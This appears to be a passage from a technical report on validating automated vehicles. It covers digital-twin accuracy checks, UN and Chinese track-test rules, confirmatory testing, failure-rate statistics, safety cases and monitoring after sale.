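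Engineers also have to align the simulated and measured curves in time. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a common method, which starts both curves when the signal first reaches a chosen value. This method can hide errors in brake delay. If both curves start when deceleration reaches 1 m/s², the comparison won't show that the twin brakes 0.2 seconds too early. Engineers should instead align the curves at an event outside the braking system, such as the other car's wheel crossing the lane marking.

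Because real runs vary, comparing one real run with one simulated run cannot show whether a difference comes from an error in the twin or from chance. A t-test can help, but it usually assumes that the twin is accurate and rejects that assumption only if chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Used this way, it is more likely to pass an inaccurate twin when the team runs fewer tests. Suppose the virtual car always ends up 3 metres behind the target, while the real one ends up 2 metres behind it on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The test rejects the twin at the usual 5% level after ten track runs, but not after three runs with the same average and spread.

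A stricter method is to set a tolerance beforehand and accept the twin only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. In this example, the interval runs from 0.4 to 1.6 metres after ten runs, and from −1 to 3 metres after three. With a tolerance of 2 metres, the twin would pass after ten runs but not after three.

How much error is acceptable depends on how the digital twin is used. An error of 2 metres does little harm if engineers use the twin only to choose scenarios for the test track, but it is far too large if they want to show that a car meets the 11.8-metre limit of Regulation No. 157.

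### Why realistic images are not enough

A rendered image can look real to a person yet lack details that a perception network may have learned to rely on, such as the noise of a camera chip or the fine texture of asphalt. Ciuffo and colleagues list camera effects that a model should reproduce, including lens flare, bright fringes around lamps and exposure adjustment. If a real camera needs half a second to adjust at the end of a tunnel, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 metres with poor images. A virtual camera that adjusts instantly would not reproduce this problem.

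The more reliable check is to run the same network on recorded and simulated images of the same scene and compare its detections. One measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, the network might draw a box 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high around a pedestrian in the recorded image, and a box of the same size 10 pixels further right in the simulated one. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the result is 0.6. This measure works only when the network detects the pedestrian in both images, so engineers also have to count the misses and record how far away the pedestrian was when first detected.

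Developers can also check a digital twin by testing driving models in its simulated rain and darkness. In their 2026 survey of simulation and synthetic data, Humnabadkar and colleagues report that driving models which combine vision and language lose 20 to 30% of their performance in low light and 15 to 25% in heavy rain. If such a model drives as well in the twin's rain as in its sunshine, the simulated rain is probably too mild, although these figures do not measure the gap between simulation and reality.

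Real images with full labels would help with such comparisons, but they are scarce. Fewer than 10% of the driving datasets in the survey combine 2D boxes around objects, 3D boxes and pixel-by-pixel labels.

### A Volvo on the track and in the simulator

A three-year research project set out to measure the gap between simulated and physical test results. Its nine partners included four companies with simulation expertise, two academic groups and the operator of a test track. They used a Volvo XC90 with computers that could log its sensor data and control its steering, brakes and throttle. The partners divided five use cases among themselves, tested them physically and virtually, and compared the results.

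*Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) describes 17 obstacles that participants identified. The study consisted of a four-hour workshop with seven participants, followed by a survey of the partners that received ten responses. It does not measure the size of the gap between simulated and real results.

The track data, which should have served as the standard for the simulations, had several problems. Sensors failed or recorded distorted values, so far fewer test cases had complete results. The real and virtual logs used different time steps, and the partners struggled to find a common starting point, especially when a signal triggered an actuator such as a brake. One respondent said that there were too few runs per scenario for statistically significant conclusions. Others complained that only suppliers can build accurate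 models of their own sensors, and that suppliers are unwilling to reveal the sensors' weaknesses.

Every workshop participant mentioned the shortage of track time. According to two respondents, the partners changed scenarios and had to adjust the simulations by hand several times. One of the two added that measurements were rushed and poorly documented. These problems are understandable in a research project, but they make it harder to separate calibration from validation. If engineers adjust a simulation after seeing the track results, its agreement with those results is weak evidence of its accuracy.

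These are the recollections of a small group, and a manufacturer with its own track and sensors may do better. Still, the participants had tried to compare simulated results with real ones, which is the comparison that trust in a simulator depends on, and much of their trouble was with the real-world data. Any estimate of the gap between simulation and reality based on such data would be quite uncertain.

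### What regulators ask for

Regulators have not set a general figure for how accurate a simulator must be. Ciuffo and colleagues consider setting one practically impossible because there are so many kinds of virtual test. Authorities instead rely on a credibility assessment, in which the manufacturer must show that a simulation is accurate enough for the way its results are used. Besides validation, the authority examines where the input data came from, which software version produced the results and whether the staff were competent.

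The annex on virtual testing in UNECE's Regulation No. 171 applies to driver assistance and consists largely of recommendations. The manufacturer should write a "simulation handbook" covering the purpose, assumptions and limits of its toolchain (the simulator and all its models), and it has to justify the tolerance it chose. The scrutiny a model needs depends on how strongly it influences the system and how badly an error could hurt someone.

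The authority's assessor may audit these documents and test the complete toolchain. If the virtual and physical results do not match, the assessor can ask for either kind of test to be repeated, and the manufacturer has to explain the difference. However, the annex advises assessors not to replace the manufacturer's judgment of staff competence with their own, so they rely largely on the manufacturer's assessment.

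The Joint Research Centre's voluntary guidance on the EU regulation for driverless vehicles rates the credibility of simulations on a scale from 0 to 4. The scale comes from NASA, which developed its credibility framework after the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. For validation, level 2 requires most key outputs to agree with measurements from a sufficiently similar system. Level 4 requires all outputs to agree with the real system over its full range of operation in its real environment. A driving simulator can hardly reach level 4, because much of its value is in simulating situations that nobody can stage, and its outputs for those situations can't be compared with real measurements.

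The new UN rules extend credibility requirements to automated driving systems. According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft of GTR No. 26 requires manufacturers to document assumptions, sources of uncertainty and numerical errors, and to explain discrepancies between simulated and real results. rFpro sells driving simulation software, so it has an interest in stressing these duties. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a list of amendments from two weeks before the June vote, includes a new GTR paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Regulation No. 185 has the same technical content, so the duty should apply there too.

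The declared scope also affects how authorities can run their own checks. In *ADS* (2026), a proposal to explain a paragraph of the draft of No. 185, the European Commission wrote that authorities may run confirmatory tests virtually, but should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. If a manufacturer declares a narrow scope, the authority will have to do more checks with a real car.

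Authorities still lack common standards for judging the credibility of simulations. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers the subject but is not yet final. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a May workshop on virtual testing in vehicle rules more generally. Most participants wanted to build on the ADS regulation, but they had not yet agreed on uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels. Until they do, one authority may accept a simulator that another would reject, and under No. 185 the more lenient authority's approval will also count in the other's country.

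### Scenarios that nobody can repeat on a track

Engineers can validate a digital twin only where they have real measurements, but they need it most for situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage. A twin may match the real car in 50 gentle cut-ins on a dry track. If engineers then use it to predict what happens in a cut-in at 20 m/s in freezing rain, they are extrapolating, and the 50 matches may be weak evidence that the prediction is accurate.

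Ciuffo and colleagues accept that manufacturers will use toolchains beyond the range in which they validated them. They propose validating each model separately as well as the whole toolchain, and preferring models based on physics. Hard braking on ice, for example, requires no other car, so engineers can measure it safely on an empty track. If the models of tyres, brakes and sensors are each valid under the required conditions, the simulator can combine them into a scenario that nobody has driven. A model that only fits a curve to past measurements cannot be used this way, because it is reliable only within their range.

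Simulation is a good guide to the car's motion, since the laws of mechanics are the same in an emergency as in ordinary braking. It is a much weaker guide to perception, because no known law predicts how a trained network will respond to a combination of conditions that engineers have tested only separately. The conditions can also interact, as when spray from a lorry weakens the lidar signal at the same time as water reduces the tyres' grip.

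Simulated results can be trusted least where they depend on how other road users behave. Testers cannot deliberately put unsuspecting drivers in mortal danger to see how they react, and there are few recordings of real near-crashes to use instead.

Simulated failures outside the validated range are still useful, because engineers can look for the fault in the software or try a milder version on the track. A simulated pass there deserves less trust. It can support a claim about braking distance if engineers have measured the tyres and brakes under those conditions. Engineers need sensor data from real freezing rain to support a claim that the car will detect a pedestrian in it.

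## Testing on closed sites

On a closed site, engineers can put a real car into a dangerous situation, record what it does and repeat the situation without endangering anyone. A simulator can also repeat situations, but it uses models of the sensors, tyres and computers. On public roads everything is real, but testers have to wait for events such as a close cut-in. Testers on a closed site can also cause faults deliberately, for example by disconnecting a camera at 120 km/h, which would be irresponsible among other drivers. Regulation No. 171, UNECE's rule for driver assistance, allows them to induce faults and to push the car to the limits of its operating range.

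However, track tests are slow. If one run takes ten minutes, including driving back to the start and resetting the target, engineers can complete 48 runs in an eight-hour day. The grid of 1,120 simulated cut-ins described earlier would take more than 23 days, or 70 days with three runs per point. Engineers therefore test only a small selection of scenarios on the track, and use some of those runs to check the simulator.

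### What a site has to contain

The layout of a closed site depends on the tests to be run there. China's track standard for automated driving, GB/T 41798, includes tests in a tunnel, at a roundabout, on a slip road, at a toll station, in roadworks and at bus stops. For a junction with direction lights, the Standardization Administration of China's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2022) specifies a turning radius of at least 15 metres and a speed limit of 40 km/h. Regulation No. 171 requires an S-bend whose two curves have radii of 787 and 374 metres, unless the authority agrees to another shape.

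Motorway tests need a long straight. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² takes about 280 metres to reach 120 km/h. If it then holds that speed for the last ten seconds before a predicted collision, it covers another 330 metres, and it needs more than 90 metres to stop at 6 m/s². A single run therefore needs about 700 metres.

In *Interpretation of the National Standard GB/T 41798-2022 Intelligent and connected vehicles*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2024) count more than ten national test bases in China, including one in Wuxi, and over 40 local ones, including sites in Changzhou and Chongqing. Most of the local sites are in the east of the country.

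### One day on the track

To test whether a car stops for a pedestrian crossing the road, the team first sets up accurate timing and positioning. Siemens's Kia EV6, one of the test cars in the AITHENA project, has six cameras, five radars, two lidars and a precise satellite receiver. According to Gkentsidis and colleagues, this receiver is the master clock, and the data recorder passes its time to the other sensors. If two clocks differ by 10 milliseconds, a car moving at 30 m/s appears 30 centimetres from its true position.

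Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres. Track teams therefore place a second receiver at a surveyed point, where it measures the current error and broadcasts a correction. This reduces the position error of the moving vehicles to a few centimetres. China's standard accepts errors of up to 10 centimetres and requires at least 50 measurements a second, which at 30 m/s means one every 60 centimetres.

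A soft dummy with moving limbs represents the pedestrian, and in other tests a soft shell that breaks apart on impact represents a car. Both ride on low, motorised platforms that the test car can drive over. Under No. 171, a dummy must resemble a person to whichever sensors the system uses, so for a car with radar it has to reflect radar waves much as a body does. Testers may also use ordinary production cars or driverless robotised vehicles as other traffic. A driving robot uses motors attached to the steering wheel and pedals, and can repeat the same path far more precisely than a human driver. The test car doesn't need one while its own system is driving, but a robot can act as its driver, for example by turning the wheel with a set force.

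The platform's computer receives the test car's position by radio and starts the dummy at the right moment. No. 171 requires the dummy to move at 5 km/h, or at most 0.4 km/h slower, at right angles to the car's path. The testers must time it so that the dummy would meet the car's front within 20 centimetres of the middle if the car did not brake. At 5 km/h the dummy covers that distance in 0.14 seconds. Keeping within the speed tolerance is not enough, because a dummy that is 0.4 km/h too slow for four seconds ends up 44 centimetres short.

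The person in the car must not correct the steering, and the system must be active from at least ten seconds before the predicted collision or from when the target is 250 metres away, whichever is later. A run that breaks these conditions is invalid rather than failed. Testers should decide whether a run is valid before they check whether the car stopped, or they may be tempted to discard failures and keep lucky passes.

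Engineers should check their recordings before leaving the test site. One participant in the Volvo project described by Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad warned that sensor glitches may appear only when engineers process the data, too late for a workaround. Other participants recommended trying out the whole process, from recording to analysis, and scheduling spare days on the track.

### The speeds and pass conditions of Regulation No. 171

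The annex on physical tests in No. 171 is a useful example because its speeds and tolerances are public, although No. 171 does not test full automation. The approval authority or its technical service runs or watches the tests. Each situation has a base test and extended tests that vary the conditions.

| Base test | Test car | Other road user | Timing or position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead | Speed based on the manufacturer's declaration | Car travelling 50 km/h slower | Centrelines at most 0.5 m apart |
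| Slow cut-in | 50 km/h | Car at 10 km/h | 0 s to collision when the lane change ends |
| Fast cut-in | 120 km/h | Car at 70 km/h | 1.5 s to collision when the lane change ends |
| Cut-out | 70 km/h | Car at 50 km/h that swerves around a stationary one | Swerve begins 3 s before that car would hit the stationary one |
| Crossing pedestrian | Speed based on the manufacturer's declaration | Dummy at 5 km/h | Middle of the car's front, within 0.2 m |
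| Crossing bicycle | Speed based on the manufacturer's declaration | Dummy at 15 km/h, hidden while it accelerates | Middle of the car's front, within 0.2 m |

In the fast cut-in, the cars close at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and the other car takes about 3.1 seconds to complete its 60-metre lane change. If the test car has not braked by then, the gap is 1.5 s × 13.9 m/s = 20.8 metres. The example car from the section on digital twins, with its delay of 0.75 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², needs 26.5 metres to avoid a collision at this closing speed. It therefore has to start responding at least 0.4 seconds before the lane change ends.

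In the slow cut-in, the test car has to respond even earlier relative to the end of the lane change. The closing speed is 11.1 m/s, the lane change takes about five seconds, and a test car that did not brake would hit the other car just as the lane change ended. The example car needs 18.6 metres, so it must start responding 1.7 seconds before that point. A system that ignores other cars until they have settled in its lane would crash in both tests.

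The authority judges a run by the regulation's technical requirements and by what the manufacturer has declared, so no row of the table has a single pass mark. For example, the manufacturer states whether the system can avoid a pedestrian who crosses at a junction, and under what preconditions. The test then confirms that statement. A manufacturer that declares less therefore faces an easier test, although some situations have a lower limit. With stationary and slower cars, pedestrians and bicycles, the authority also checks that the system performs as well as the safety systems covered by other UN regulations, such as automatic emergency braking.

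The authority carries out each base test at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, the authority allows a third, and the system passes if two of the three succeed. The authority may also require more runs to confirm the declared limits.

In the extended tests, the authority changes the type of vehicle that cuts in, the speeds, the time to collision and the sharpness of the manoeuvre. It may change several of these in the same run, which saves track time. But if the car fails such a run, the testers need more runs to find out which change was responsible.

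### What China's track standard adds

GB/T 41798 applies to automated driving of Level 3 and above, and its tests cover much more of a normal journey than the track tests in No. 171. Besides handling cut-ins and crossing pedestrians, a car may have to obey traffic lights, pass through a toll station and deal with an oncoming vehicle that has strayed into its lane. The testers choose the items that fit the areas where the car is designed to drive. The car must complete them all in automated mode, and the manufacturer may not change the software or hardware between items.

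Many of the pass conditions concern ordinary driving rather than collisions. At a red light, a passenger car that is going straight on or turning left must stop within 2 metres of the line without crossing it, and move off within 3 seconds of the light turning green. For lorries and buses, the limits are 4 metres and 5 seconds. A car turning right must not stop, even at red, so a car programmed for a country that forbids this would fail. At an ordinary stop, a bus must pull in without reversing, with its front doorstep no more than 0.3 metres from the inner side of the lane. According to Feng and colleagues, the car also fails if it drives over a solid line or uses its lights incorrectly.

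The standard also tests how the car behaves at the limits of its ODD. In nine of the tests, including those in the tunnel and the roadworks, the person on board must not intervene if the car announces that it has reached its design limits, and the car must handle the situation without hitting the target. Another test checks that the system gives up control when the driver intervenes on a straight road and does not switch itself back on. Feng and colleagues criticise the standard for not defining when a driver should take over or how long the takeover may last.

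In the Chinese tests, a vehicle has to succeed in all three runs of each test, which is stricter than the UN rule of two successes in up to three runs. A car that handles a situation correctly nine times out of ten has a 97% chance of passing the UN base test and a 73% chance of passing the Chinese one. The next section covers how much such a pass proves about the car's safety.

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is only recommended. It will soon matter much more because, 蔺 reports, laboratories are to use it for the confirmation tests under the mandatory GB 44721-2026. These tests will supplement an examination of the manufacturer's safety management and its safety file for the vehicle.

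Feng and colleagues, who work at a vehicle-testing institute, acknowledge gaps in the standard. It requires concrete or asphalt with good grip and does not cover gravel, muddy, wet or snowy roads. Its targets are common cars, bicycles and motorcycles, so it does not test how a car responds to cattle or sheep on a country road. The methods for darkness and bad weather are in an informative annex, which is not binding. They conclude that a car that meets the standard may still not be able to handle all complex traffic.

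### Confirmatory testing under Regulation No. 185

Under the new UN rules, the manufacturer chooses and runs most of the tests and uses the results in its safety case. The approval authority then runs confirmatory tests to check this evidence.

The assessor selects the scenarios. In an April 2026 paper for UNECE, the European Commission explained that the choice depends on the automated feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The assessor may also consider the system description, the safety concept and the manufacturer's safety claims. The tests can take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

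A manufacturer might claim that its car avoids a collision whenever another vehicle cuts in at a closing speed of up to 15 m/s and a gap of at least 35 metres. The assessor could test this at 14 m/s and 36 metres. At the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), the assessor could wet the track and check whether a car designed for dry roads detects the change in time. Outside the ODD, good performance may mean that the system does not switch on.

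SAE International, the engineering association that defined the automation levels, wanted a more specific explanation. One of its proposals to UNECE described confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's tests, except for real-world tests that nobody can repeat exactly. Another suggested that authorities could point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. Repeating the manufacturer's tests can reveal misreported results, but authorities need new scenarios to find out whether the manufacturer left out difficult ones.

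A failed run is more informative under this approach than in a fixed test. If the car in the example hits the target at 14 m/s, the claim about cut-ins is false as written. The assessor should first rule out an error in the set-up, then ask why the manufacturer's own tests did not reveal the problem. Repeating the run until the car succeeds would not explain this. The reason may also affect other claims that rely on the same simulator or test team. A successful run supports the claim only near the values tested.

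### A real car in simulated traffic

In a hybrid test, a real car drives on an empty track and responds to traffic that exists only in a simulator. The best-known form is vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The simulator receives the car's position, places it in a virtual copy of the road and sends data about the virtual traffic back to the car. If the car brakes, its real tyres and brakes determine how quickly it slows down. If it hits a virtual lorry, there is no physical target to rebuild. In AITHENA, Gkentsidis and colleagues included vehicle-in-the-loop set-ups so that engineers could validate prototypes early.

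Engineers can feed in the virtual traffic at two points. The simpler method adds virtual vehicles to the list of objects that the perception software passes to the planner. This tests planning, steering and braking, but it skips perception, so it can't show whether the car would have detected the lorry. It also requires an object list, which an end-to-end system may not have.

The other method stimulates the sensors. Engineers draw the lorry into the camera images, add points to the lidar data or use a device that returns artificial radar echoes. The signals have to agree with each other and with the real surroundings. If the camera shows a lorry where the lidar measures empty road, the software may discard the lorry as an error. A real lamp post in front of the virtual lorry must also hide part of it.

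Delays can distort the result of a hybrid test. Suppose it takes 0.1 seconds to measure the car's position, update the simulation and return the data. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the virtual lorry then appears 1 metre further away than it should be. This has the same effect as a slower reaction, so a car that would have avoided the collision on the road may crash in the test. The simulator can largely correct for this by predicting where the car will be 0.1 seconds later. If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² during that time, the prediction is wrong by only 3 centimetres.

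Errors in heading can be more serious. If the car's measured heading is wrong by half a degree, a virtual vehicle 50 metres ahead appears 44 centimetres too far to one side. That is more than the 37.5 centimetres of sideways movement at which the first driver model in No. 157 starts to respond. The car may brake for a vehicle that is staying in its own lane, and the testers may blame the driving software for an error in the equipment.

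### When the manufacturer knows the test

Developers practise the tests that their car has to pass. If the car hits the dummy in a published scenario, they change the software until the car stops in time, and the change may help more in that scenario than on the road. Even if nobody intends to cheat, a model trained on recordings from the test site may learn to recognise the seams of the soft car, the edge of the platform or the barriers behind them. It will then perform better on that site than anywhere else.

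Some systems also need changes before they can run on a track. For example, a motorway system may not switch on because it detects that the track is not a motorway. No. 171 allows manufacturers to modify the system for this purpose, but they must document the change and any effect on the result. An authority has good reason to examine these changes closely, since the modified software exists only for the test.

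Changing the targets makes it harder to tune a system to them. Testers can replace the soft car with a production car driven by a robot, at least in tests where a collision is unlikely. They can also use a dummy of a different size, turn it to face another way or run the test at night. No. 171 includes all three variations for pedestrians, although it mentions night only for crossings at junctions.

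Authorities can also keep the exact values secret until the day of the test. If a manufacturer knows only that the time to collision will be between 1 and 2 seconds, it has to build a system that works across the whole range. No. 171 lets the authority choose the combinations of values within the limits the manufacturer has declared. Under No. 185, the assessor will have even more freedom because the scenarios themselves can differ from one car to the next.

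Varying the tests makes results harder to compare. If one car fails a cut-in at 1.2 seconds to collision and another passes at 1.8, the results don't show which is better. A fixed list like China's allows a fair comparison but is also the easiest to practise for. No. 171 combines the two by adding varied tests to its base tests, although even the base tests depend partly on what each manufacturer declares.

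An authority could instead draw the values at random from a published range, so that every car faces the same difficulty on average. Over thousands of simulated runs, the differences between draws would almost average out, but with the two or three runs per scenario that are usual on a track, luck would still strongly affect which car did better.

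## How much test evidence is enough

A car that completes 60 track runs without a failure may still fail in one run out of 20 on average. If a car fails at a rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 60 clean runs is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which that result would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of 4.9% for 60 runs, and about 3/n when n is above roughly 30.

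The two or three runs of an official track test therefore prove very little by themselves. A car that completes two clean runs, enough for a UN base test, could still fail in up to 78% of runs. After the three clean runs that China's standard requires, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. To show that a car fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 clean runs, which would take two months on the track at 48 runs a day.

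### Deaths are too rare to count in advance

In 2016 researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to road deaths. The US rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

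Even a system twice as safe as the average driver would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of none. A single death raises the required distance to 435 million miles. A system that is 20% safer than the average driver needs about six billion miles for a 50% chance of proving that it is safer.

Minor crashes are far more common than fatal ones, so a few million miles are enough to compare minor-crash rates. But the two kinds often happen in different situations, so a car that avoids minor crashes may still have a fatal one, for example by driving into a lorry lying across the motorway.

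Fleets have grown since 2016. If each of the 8,000 robotaxis in service in 2025 drives 50,000 miles a year, together they cover 275 million miles in about eight months. However, they belong to several companies and run different software on different roads, so nobody can simply add up their miles. This evidence is also available only after passengers and pedestrians have borne the risk.

### When the runs are not independent

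The 3/n rule assumes that each run is sampled independently from the conditions the claim covers, that the car stays the same, and that testers notice every failure. Sixty repeats of one pedestrian test violate the first assumption. The braking varies a little, but the cameras record the same dummy in the same light, so a network that detects it once will probably detect it every time. The bound then applies only to that dummy on that day, and the 60 runs may provide little more evidence about pedestrians in general than one run would.

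Repeated runs can add even less evidence in simulation, and they add none if the program always gives the same output for the same input. The grid of 1,120 cut-ins from the section on digital twins is also not a random sample of traffic. Passing every case is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the failure rate on the road is below 3/1,120.

Testers also have to set the number of runs in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, a car that fails one run in 20 will eventually pass 60 in a row, after about 400 runs on average.

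### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

Most miles are uneventful, and scenario testing tries to skip them. Engineers list the situations that could lead to a crash, estimate how often each occurs and test each one separately:

crash rate = Σ f_s · p_s

Here f_s is how often situation s occurs per million miles, and p_s is the chance that the car crashes in that situation. Suppose a manufacturer tests three situations in simulation, draws the details of each run at random from real traffic, and records no crashes.

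| Situation | Occurrences per million miles | Clean runs | Upper bound on crashes per occurrence | Upper bound on crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cut-in | 200 | 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0060 |
| Stationary vehicle in the lane | 20 | 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| Pedestrian on the motorway | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |

The bounds add up to 0.0095 crashes per million miles, or one crash per 105 million miles. Proving the same bound by ordinary driving would take more than 300 million miles without a crash. The manufacturer could use even fewer runs with importance sampling, which runs dangerous cases more often and corrects for this afterwards.

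However, the result is only as accurate as the exposure data in the second column. If pedestrians walk onto these motorways ten times as often as the manufacturer assumed, the total rises from 0.0095 to 0.023.

A situation missing from the list can matter even more. If an unforeseen situation occurs once per million miles and the car crashes in half of these cases, it adds 0.5 crashes per million miles, more than 50 times the total for the three listed situations.

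Engineers can use the Good–Turing formula to estimate what share of future events will be of a kind they have not yet recorded. They divide the number of kinds of event that occurred exactly once by the total number of recorded events. If 10,000 recorded events include 20 kinds that occurred only once, the estimate is 0.2%. This estimate is reliable only if future driving resembles the recorded driving, and it does not measure how dangerous the new kinds are.

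Estimating the reference rate also requires data. DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), from the French transport ministry, derives reference accident rates for automated road transport from the national accident database. It lists buses and coaches separately from vehicles in general. The choice of rate matters for a driverless shuttle, which could be safer than the average vehicle but more dangerous than the bus it replaces.

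### Coverage of the operational design domain

Coverage is the share of the operational design domain (ODD) that the manufacturer has tested. To calculate it, engineers divide the ODD into combinations of conditions. For example, four road types, five kinds of weather, three light levels and six manoeuvres make 360 combinations. If the manufacturer has tested 342 of them at least once, coverage is 95%.

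This figure can hide a serious gap, because the 18 untested combinations might be all six manoeuvres in heavy rain at night on three of the four road types. Those combinations may account for a small share of driving time but a much larger share of the risk. Coverage also counts a combination as tested after one run, although one run without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

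Each combination also contains many situations. "Rain" includes drizzle and a downpour, and a camera may cope with only one of them. Conditions that nobody included, such as spray from lorries or cattle on the road, do not lower the percentage. A team can also raise its coverage by dividing the ODD more coarsely. Coverage is most useful for finding untested areas and should not serve as a measure of safety.

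Manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, but the draft of GTR No. 26 gives no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, said in its comments on the draft that this creates an "infinite test space". No finite set of tests can cover every situation on an open road, so someone has to argue why the chosen set is enough.

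### A small safety case

UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requires virtual, track and real-world testing together with a comprehensive safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the manufacturer has to set out claims, arguments and supporting evidence in the safety case.

A manufacturer might claim that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk when other cars cut in on dry motorways. It could support this with four narrower claims.

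| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS avoids every collision that a careful driver would avoid | The runs span all gaps and speeds in the ODD, and a driver model faces the same cut-ins | Simulation: 100,000 cut-ins |
| The simulated car responds and brakes like the real one | Both give the same results within a tolerance set beforehand | Track: ten runs each of 12 cut-ins, some close to the collision boundary |
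| The real sensors detect a car cutting in as early as the simulated ones | If more than one detection in 1,000 were late, 3,000 cut-ins would very probably include one | Road: 3,000 logged cut-ins with no late detection |
| Close cut-ins are no more common than the simulation assumes | The logged roads and times of day are typical of the ODD | Road: counts of cut-ins by gap and closing speed |

If a test car meets an ordinary cut-in every ten miles, collecting the road evidence takes 30,000 miles. This is far less than 275 million miles because the road tests only have to support claims about detection and traffic, which can be tested without crashes. The simulation covers the dangerous cases, and the track runs check the simulation against the real car.

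The claims depend on each other. If the real car brakes later on the track than in simulation, the 100,000 simulated cut-ins lose much of their value, however good their results. A good road record cannot make up for this, because 3,000 ordinary cut-ins include few close ones. An assessor should also look for what is missing from the table. For example, if the team logged all its cut-ins in May, they are weak evidence of how the system handles low winter sun.

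SAE's *Clarification on crash causation* (2026) proposed that, before approval, manufacturers analyse the root cause of any collision in their real-world tests or in confirmatory tests. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would have to provide evidence that the final version deals with the cause.

### The organisation behind the evidence

A safety case covers a particular system, while a safety management system covers the company that builds it. The management system determines who can stop a release, how staff report hazards and how safety requirements reach suppliers. The new UN rules require it to cover the whole life of the ADS, from development to use on the road. According to Sidley, the draft GTR requires periodic internal and external audits. An auditor could, for instance, pick a near miss from the test logs and check whether anyone analysed it, changed the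 software and tested the change.

Audits are less useful if they check only paperwork. GlobalAutoRegs lists several proposals from July 2026 to change the guidance on these systems. One would remove the expectation that structured training develops and maintains staff competence, and focus instead on whether training plans exist and are kept up. Another would drop the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". The changes are meant to streamline the text, but a company can have a training plan and still employ people who do not understand its simulator.

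The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety management in principle but points out that rules about processes do not set a minimum level of safety. It also says the draft GTR leaves open how often audits take place, what qualifications auditors need and whether one country will recognise another's audit.

### Monitoring after sale

Under the new rules, manufacturers must keep monitoring their systems in use and report to the authorities. According to comments by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, the draft GTR has three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on broader trends.

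Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles driven with the ADS active, since ten crashes in one million miles is 100 times the crash rate of ten in 100 million. It also wants the reports to state whether the car was outside its ODD, had issued a takeover request or had received remote assistance. Level 3 cars are especially hard to assess because their owners use the ADS for only part of a trip, and a driver may take control just one second before impact.

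The manufacturers' alliance objects to some of the reporting thresholds. One is "medical attention", which it says could include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is whether the car needs towing. A light knock can damage a sensor and leave an automated car undrivable, so this threshold could make automated cars look worse than ordinary ones in crashes of equal severity.

Crashes are lagging indicators, because they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as short following distances, are much more frequent and could give earlier warning. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission reported on a study of such indicators to the UN working group in October 2026. The researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving, to test how well indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance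 headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, had an area under the curve of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision.

An area under the curve of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. This is a good result, but many false alarms are still likely. An indicator of this quality might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches. If one stretch in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches contain 100 crashes. The indicator would flag 80 of them along with almost 200,000 harmless stretches, so only about one alarm in 2,500 would be for a crash.

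Such an indicator is better suited to tracking a whole fleet than to judging single events. If the share of short gaps doubles after an update, engineers have a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. But the crashes in SHRP2 involved human drivers, and an ADS that reacts faster can follow more closely at the same risk. Some of the difference between crashes and other events may also come from the definition of a crash, because the gap shrinks to zero in any rear-end collision. The earlier the indicator changes before impact, the more useful it is as a warning. Regulators have not settled the question of leading metrics, which is listed for the next phase of work on the UN rules.

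### Testing again after an update

Retraining a network creates a new version of the system. According to a UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the new version needs new verification, validation and assessment, followed by a controlled release under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

Retraining a neural network can change its response to situations that the new examples did not include. Retraining may adjust millions of numbers at once, and the same numbers help the network detect cyclists, lorries and lane markings. A network retrained to recognise fallen trees may become slightly worse at recognising pedestrians with umbrellas.

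An update can lower the average failure rate and still introduce new failures. Suppose the old version failed in 10 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one fails in 6. If the old version handled five of those six correctly, the update has introduced five new failures. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions scenario by scenario and assess how serious each new failure is.

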